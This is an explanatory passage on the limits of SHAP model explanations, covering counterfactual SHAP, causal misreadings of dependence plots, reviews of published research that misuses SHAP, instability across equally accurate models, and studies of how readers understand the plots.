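Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, adapt SHAP for people who want to reverse a decision. Instead of comparing a rejected applicant with the whole training set, they use similar applicants whom the model accepts. They also add a direction for each feature, which they call the derived trend:

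$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[x'_i] - x_i\bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\mathrm{E}[x'_i]$ is the average among the accepted comparison rows. A trend of +1 suggests raising the feature, and −1 suggests lowering it.

Suppose a model scores applicants by $x^2$, with $x$ equal to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and rejects scores above 2. The applicants at −2 and 2 both score 4. For $x = 2$, the two nearest accepted values are 1 and 0, with an average score of 0.5, so the contribution is 4 − 0.5 = +3.5. The contribution for $x = -2$ is also +3.5. The SHAP value alone does not show that the applicant at 2 must lower $x$ to be accepted, while the applicant at −2 must raise it.

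The trend can also give no direction. If a model rejects only applicants whose value is near zero, a rejected applicant may have accepted neighbours at equal distances on both sides. The neighbours' average value then equals the applicant's, so the trend is 0, even though a large enough change in either direction would reverse the decision.

Albini and colleagues tested counterfactual SHAP with XGBoost models on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset. They simulated users who changed only the features with the largest positive contributions, in the suggested direction, until the decision changed. They measured the size of each change as the total distance moved in percentiles. With the 100 nearest accepted rows as comparison data, counterfactual SHAP led to smaller changes than ordinary SHAP more often than it led to larger ones, on all three datasets.

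The test does not show how much of this advantage comes from the new comparison data. Counterfactual SHAP gave each applicant a separate direction for each feature. Ordinary SHAP doesn't provide directions, so Albini and colleagues assigned each feature one direction for the whole dataset, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. A single direction would be wrong for one of the two applicants in the $x^2$ example, even with perfect contributions. Real applicants may also find some features much harder to change than others.

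The method also cannot fix a dependence plot. Each row has its own comparison data and therefore its own baseline, so dots from different rows would not share a zero line. An analyst who wants to show many rows at once could draw ICE curves instead.

### From the model to the world

SHAP's documentation includes a warning about causal conclusions, co-written by Scott Lundberg, who developed SHAP. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers who may or may not renew a subscription. They train an XGBoost model on eight features and compare its dependence plots with the true causal effects, which they know because they wrote the simulation.

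| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rises | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Falls | Small increase | Customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
| Advertising spend | Rises | None | It reflects usage and recent upgrades, which do matter |
| Sales calls | Rises too little | Increase | Another feature, interactions with the customer, takes part of the effect |
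| State of the economy | Rises | Increase | The plot is roughly correct |

The model predicts renewals well enough for financial planning, and its plots show real patterns in the data. But a manager who read the plots as causal would cut discounts and might even conclude that more bugs would increase renewals.

The discount plot is misleading because the model has no data on how much a customer needs the product. In the simulation's formula, one unit of need directly adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal, while going from no discount to the maximum of 50 percent adds 0.175. Greater need also lowers the discount a customer gets. Customers with large discounts therefore renew less often, even though the discount itself makes renewal more likely.

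Advertising spend is a different problem because the data include its causes. Dillon and colleagues correct for them with double machine learning. One model predicts advertising spend from the other features, and another predicts renewal from the same features. The analyst then tests whether the unpredicted part of spending is related to the unpredicted part of renewal. The method correctly finds no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

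For discounts, double machine learning still estimates a large negative effect, because it cannot adjust for an unmeasured cause. To measure the effect, the company would need to give some customers discounts at random, or find a situation close to random assignment. Dropping features from the model helps only in certain cases. Dropping the interactions feature brings the plot for sales calls closer to the true effect, because sales calls cause some interactions. Dropping usage would make the plot for advertising spend worse.

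The economy plot is roughly correct because in this simulation the economy is unrelated to the other features and to the hidden causes. An analyst can check the measured features for correlations, but needs knowledge of the subject or an experiment to rule out hidden causes.

### Conclusions about the world in published research

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around one row. SHAP appeared in 94 percent of the papers. Human reviewers and a language model classified each paper's claims, and the researchers resolved any disagreements.

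Researchers read a feature's strength from the attributions in 97.8 percent of the papers and its direction in 75.4 percent. Both can be legitimate statements about a model. But in 42.5 percent of the papers, researchers drew conclusions about the data itself, such as what customers prefer. That share was 16.1 percent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 percent among the rest.

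Wang and colleagues quote a typical claim: "Positive SHAP values indicate that the variable has a facilitative effect". For a model that predicts $2x$, this would mean that $x$ helps above its average and harms below it, even though increasing $x$ always increases the prediction. Another typical claim is that features with positive mean SHAP values should be recommended because they have positive effects, but every feature's mean SHAP value is zero over the comparison data.

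### Testing directions on 81 simulated datasets

Wang and colleagues also tested how often such conclusions about direction would be correct. They created 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, covering every combination of three settings for four properties: the number of features, the strength of their correlations, the number of squared terms and the number of two-way interactions. For each dataset, they tried several types of model and kept the best.

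Their direction score measures how often SHAP values and outcomes move the same way. They change one feature of a row by a small or larger step, recalculate its SHAP value, and check whether that value and the true outcome both rise or both fall. If the true outcome hardly changes, the SHAP value should hardly change either. The score is the share of agreements, averaged over the five most important features.

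This differs from reading the sign of a SHAP value. When $x$ rises from −2 to −1 in the model $x^2$, the contribution and the prediction both fall. This counts as an agreement even though the contribution at $x = -2$ is positive. A high direction score therefore does not support claims based on signs alone. It also does not fully test a dependence plot, because the researchers follow one row as they change it, whereas the plot compares different rows.

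SHAP's direction scores were high on average, and higher than LIME's, but the distribution had a long tail of datasets with much poorer scores. A researcher with real data cannot tell from the average whether their dataset is in that tail. SHAP was less dependable for strength, which Wang and colleagues measure as the rank correlation between the estimated and true importance of the features. This correlation fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases.

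SHAP itself can cause part of the disagreement, even when the model is perfect. If the true outcome were $2a + 3ab$ and a model had learned it perfectly, the direction score for $a$ would be only 50 percent, because in the half of the rows where $b = -1$, the SHAP value of $a$ rises as $a$ increases while the outcome falls.

The simulations were otherwise favourable to SHAP because the outcome depended only on the listed features and random noise, so no hidden cause, such as product need, could distort the results. The effect directions SHAP shows may be less reliable in real observational data than in these simulations.

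### Accuracy, correlation and equally good models

SHAP gave better directions when the model was more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained models with test accuracies between 70 and 90 percent and found that a gain of 5 percentage points was associated with an average increase of 0.104 in SHAP's direction score, which ranges from 0 to 1. But high accuracy did not guarantee a high score, because many different models can predict equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

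The team compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Across all datasets, a feature's rank varied on average by about 10 percent of the number of features.

Correlation between features was the most important property of the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical, one model can predict from $x_1$ and another from $x_2$ with almost the same accuracy. The marginal plot for $x_1$ rises for the first model and is flat for the second, and the data give little reason to prefer either model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings. When features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to its model, stable across equally good models, and complete all at once, and rankings from single models can flip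 up to half of the time.

Averaging SHAP values over the ten best models modestly improved the directions, but some cases were still poor. Wang and colleagues also suggest checking whether equally accurate models rank the features similarly. Agreement between rankings correlated at 0.79 with the strength score but only 0.33 with the direction score. Comparing several models' dependence plots would be a better way to check direction than comparing their rankings.

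Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can use SHAP to generate hypotheses but should not use it to confirm them. They cite as a good example a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurants' survival, then estimated those features' effects with a causal method.

### How researchers use the plots

Many medical papers that use SHAP have no dependence plot. For *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) searched PubMed for papers on machine learning and SHAP from the first week of April 2024. Of the 33 accessible papers, 81.8 percent had no dependence plot, while 84.8 percent had a summary plot such as a beeswarm. The search covered only one week, but if the papers were a random sample, the true share without a dependence plot could be anywhere from about 66 to 91 percent.

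Kim, Lee and Seo also complain that most of the six papers with dependence plots showed only scatter plots of single features. These are still dependence plots in the usual sense, but interactions are harder to find when the points aren't coloured by a second feature.

*The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* is a wider review of 76 publications. SHAP appeared in 63 of them and partial dependence plots in only 8. Thirty used SHAP to explain individual predictions, and the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues apply most directly to that use.

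Some researchers word their conclusions carefully. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of patients with septic shock, presents its dependence plots as descriptions of the model and states that it draws no causal conclusions. It also reports that the comparison data were 100 randomly chosen training rows, which readers need to know to interpret the zero line.

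CLE-SH is a software package that applies statistical tests to SHAP values and describes the results in sentences. For a feature with a few categories, it tests whether the average contribution in each category differs from zero. It uses a t-test if the values follow a normal distribution and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test otherwise. Kim and colleagues describe this as a way to decide whether a feature consistently contributes positively or negatively within a range of values.

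A significant result shows that the contributions lie mostly on one side of the baseline, not that changing the feature would matter much. In the earlier example of a condition that 1 percent of patients have, everyone without it has a contribution of −0.1. With exact SHAP values, these contributions are identical, so even a trivial effect would look certain. Kim and colleagues warn that large datasets can make negligible effects significant. The test also treats the contributions as independent observations, although they all come from one model, so even a very small p-value cannot show that a retrained model would give the same sign.

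For continuous features, the package fits a straight line, a parabola and an S-shaped curve to the dots and keeps the significant curve with the smallest error. Across five medical datasets, the S-curve fitted best for 39 of 51 features, the parabola for 9 and the line for 3. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relationships are usually nonlinear. They may be right, but the S-curve has an advantage in this comparison because it has four adjustable parameters and the line has two.

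The package also fits separate curves for groups defined by a second feature. In data on metabolic syndrome, the S-curves for waist circumference differed between men and women. The package tests only the overall gap between the curves, so it can miss a difference between groups whose curves cross. In the X-shaped cloud from the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, one group's curve is above the other's on the right and equally far below it on the left, so the average gap is zero.

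### What readers understand

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged explanations in light of European data protection law. Some found the SHAP plots uninformative or too difficult, and two thought they might be misleading, but one felt that SHAP did make the model understandable. Several comments concerned the graphics, and one expert suggested that plain text would suit ordinary consumers better. These opinions about usefulness do not show whether the participants interpreted the plots correctly.

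In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) measured understanding in studies with 818 people without machine-learning expertise. Participants saw explanations of loan decisions in one of several formats, including two SHAP charts, LIME bar charts and ceteris-paribus profiles, which are ICE curves for a single row. Formats that printed the size of each feature's contribution improved comprehension. People who understood a biased model better also trusted it less, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias.

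Both studies used explanations of single predictions, so they do not show how well people read dependence plots. The comprehension questions in the loan study covered whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still wrongly expect that lowering a feature with a positive contribution would lower the prediction.
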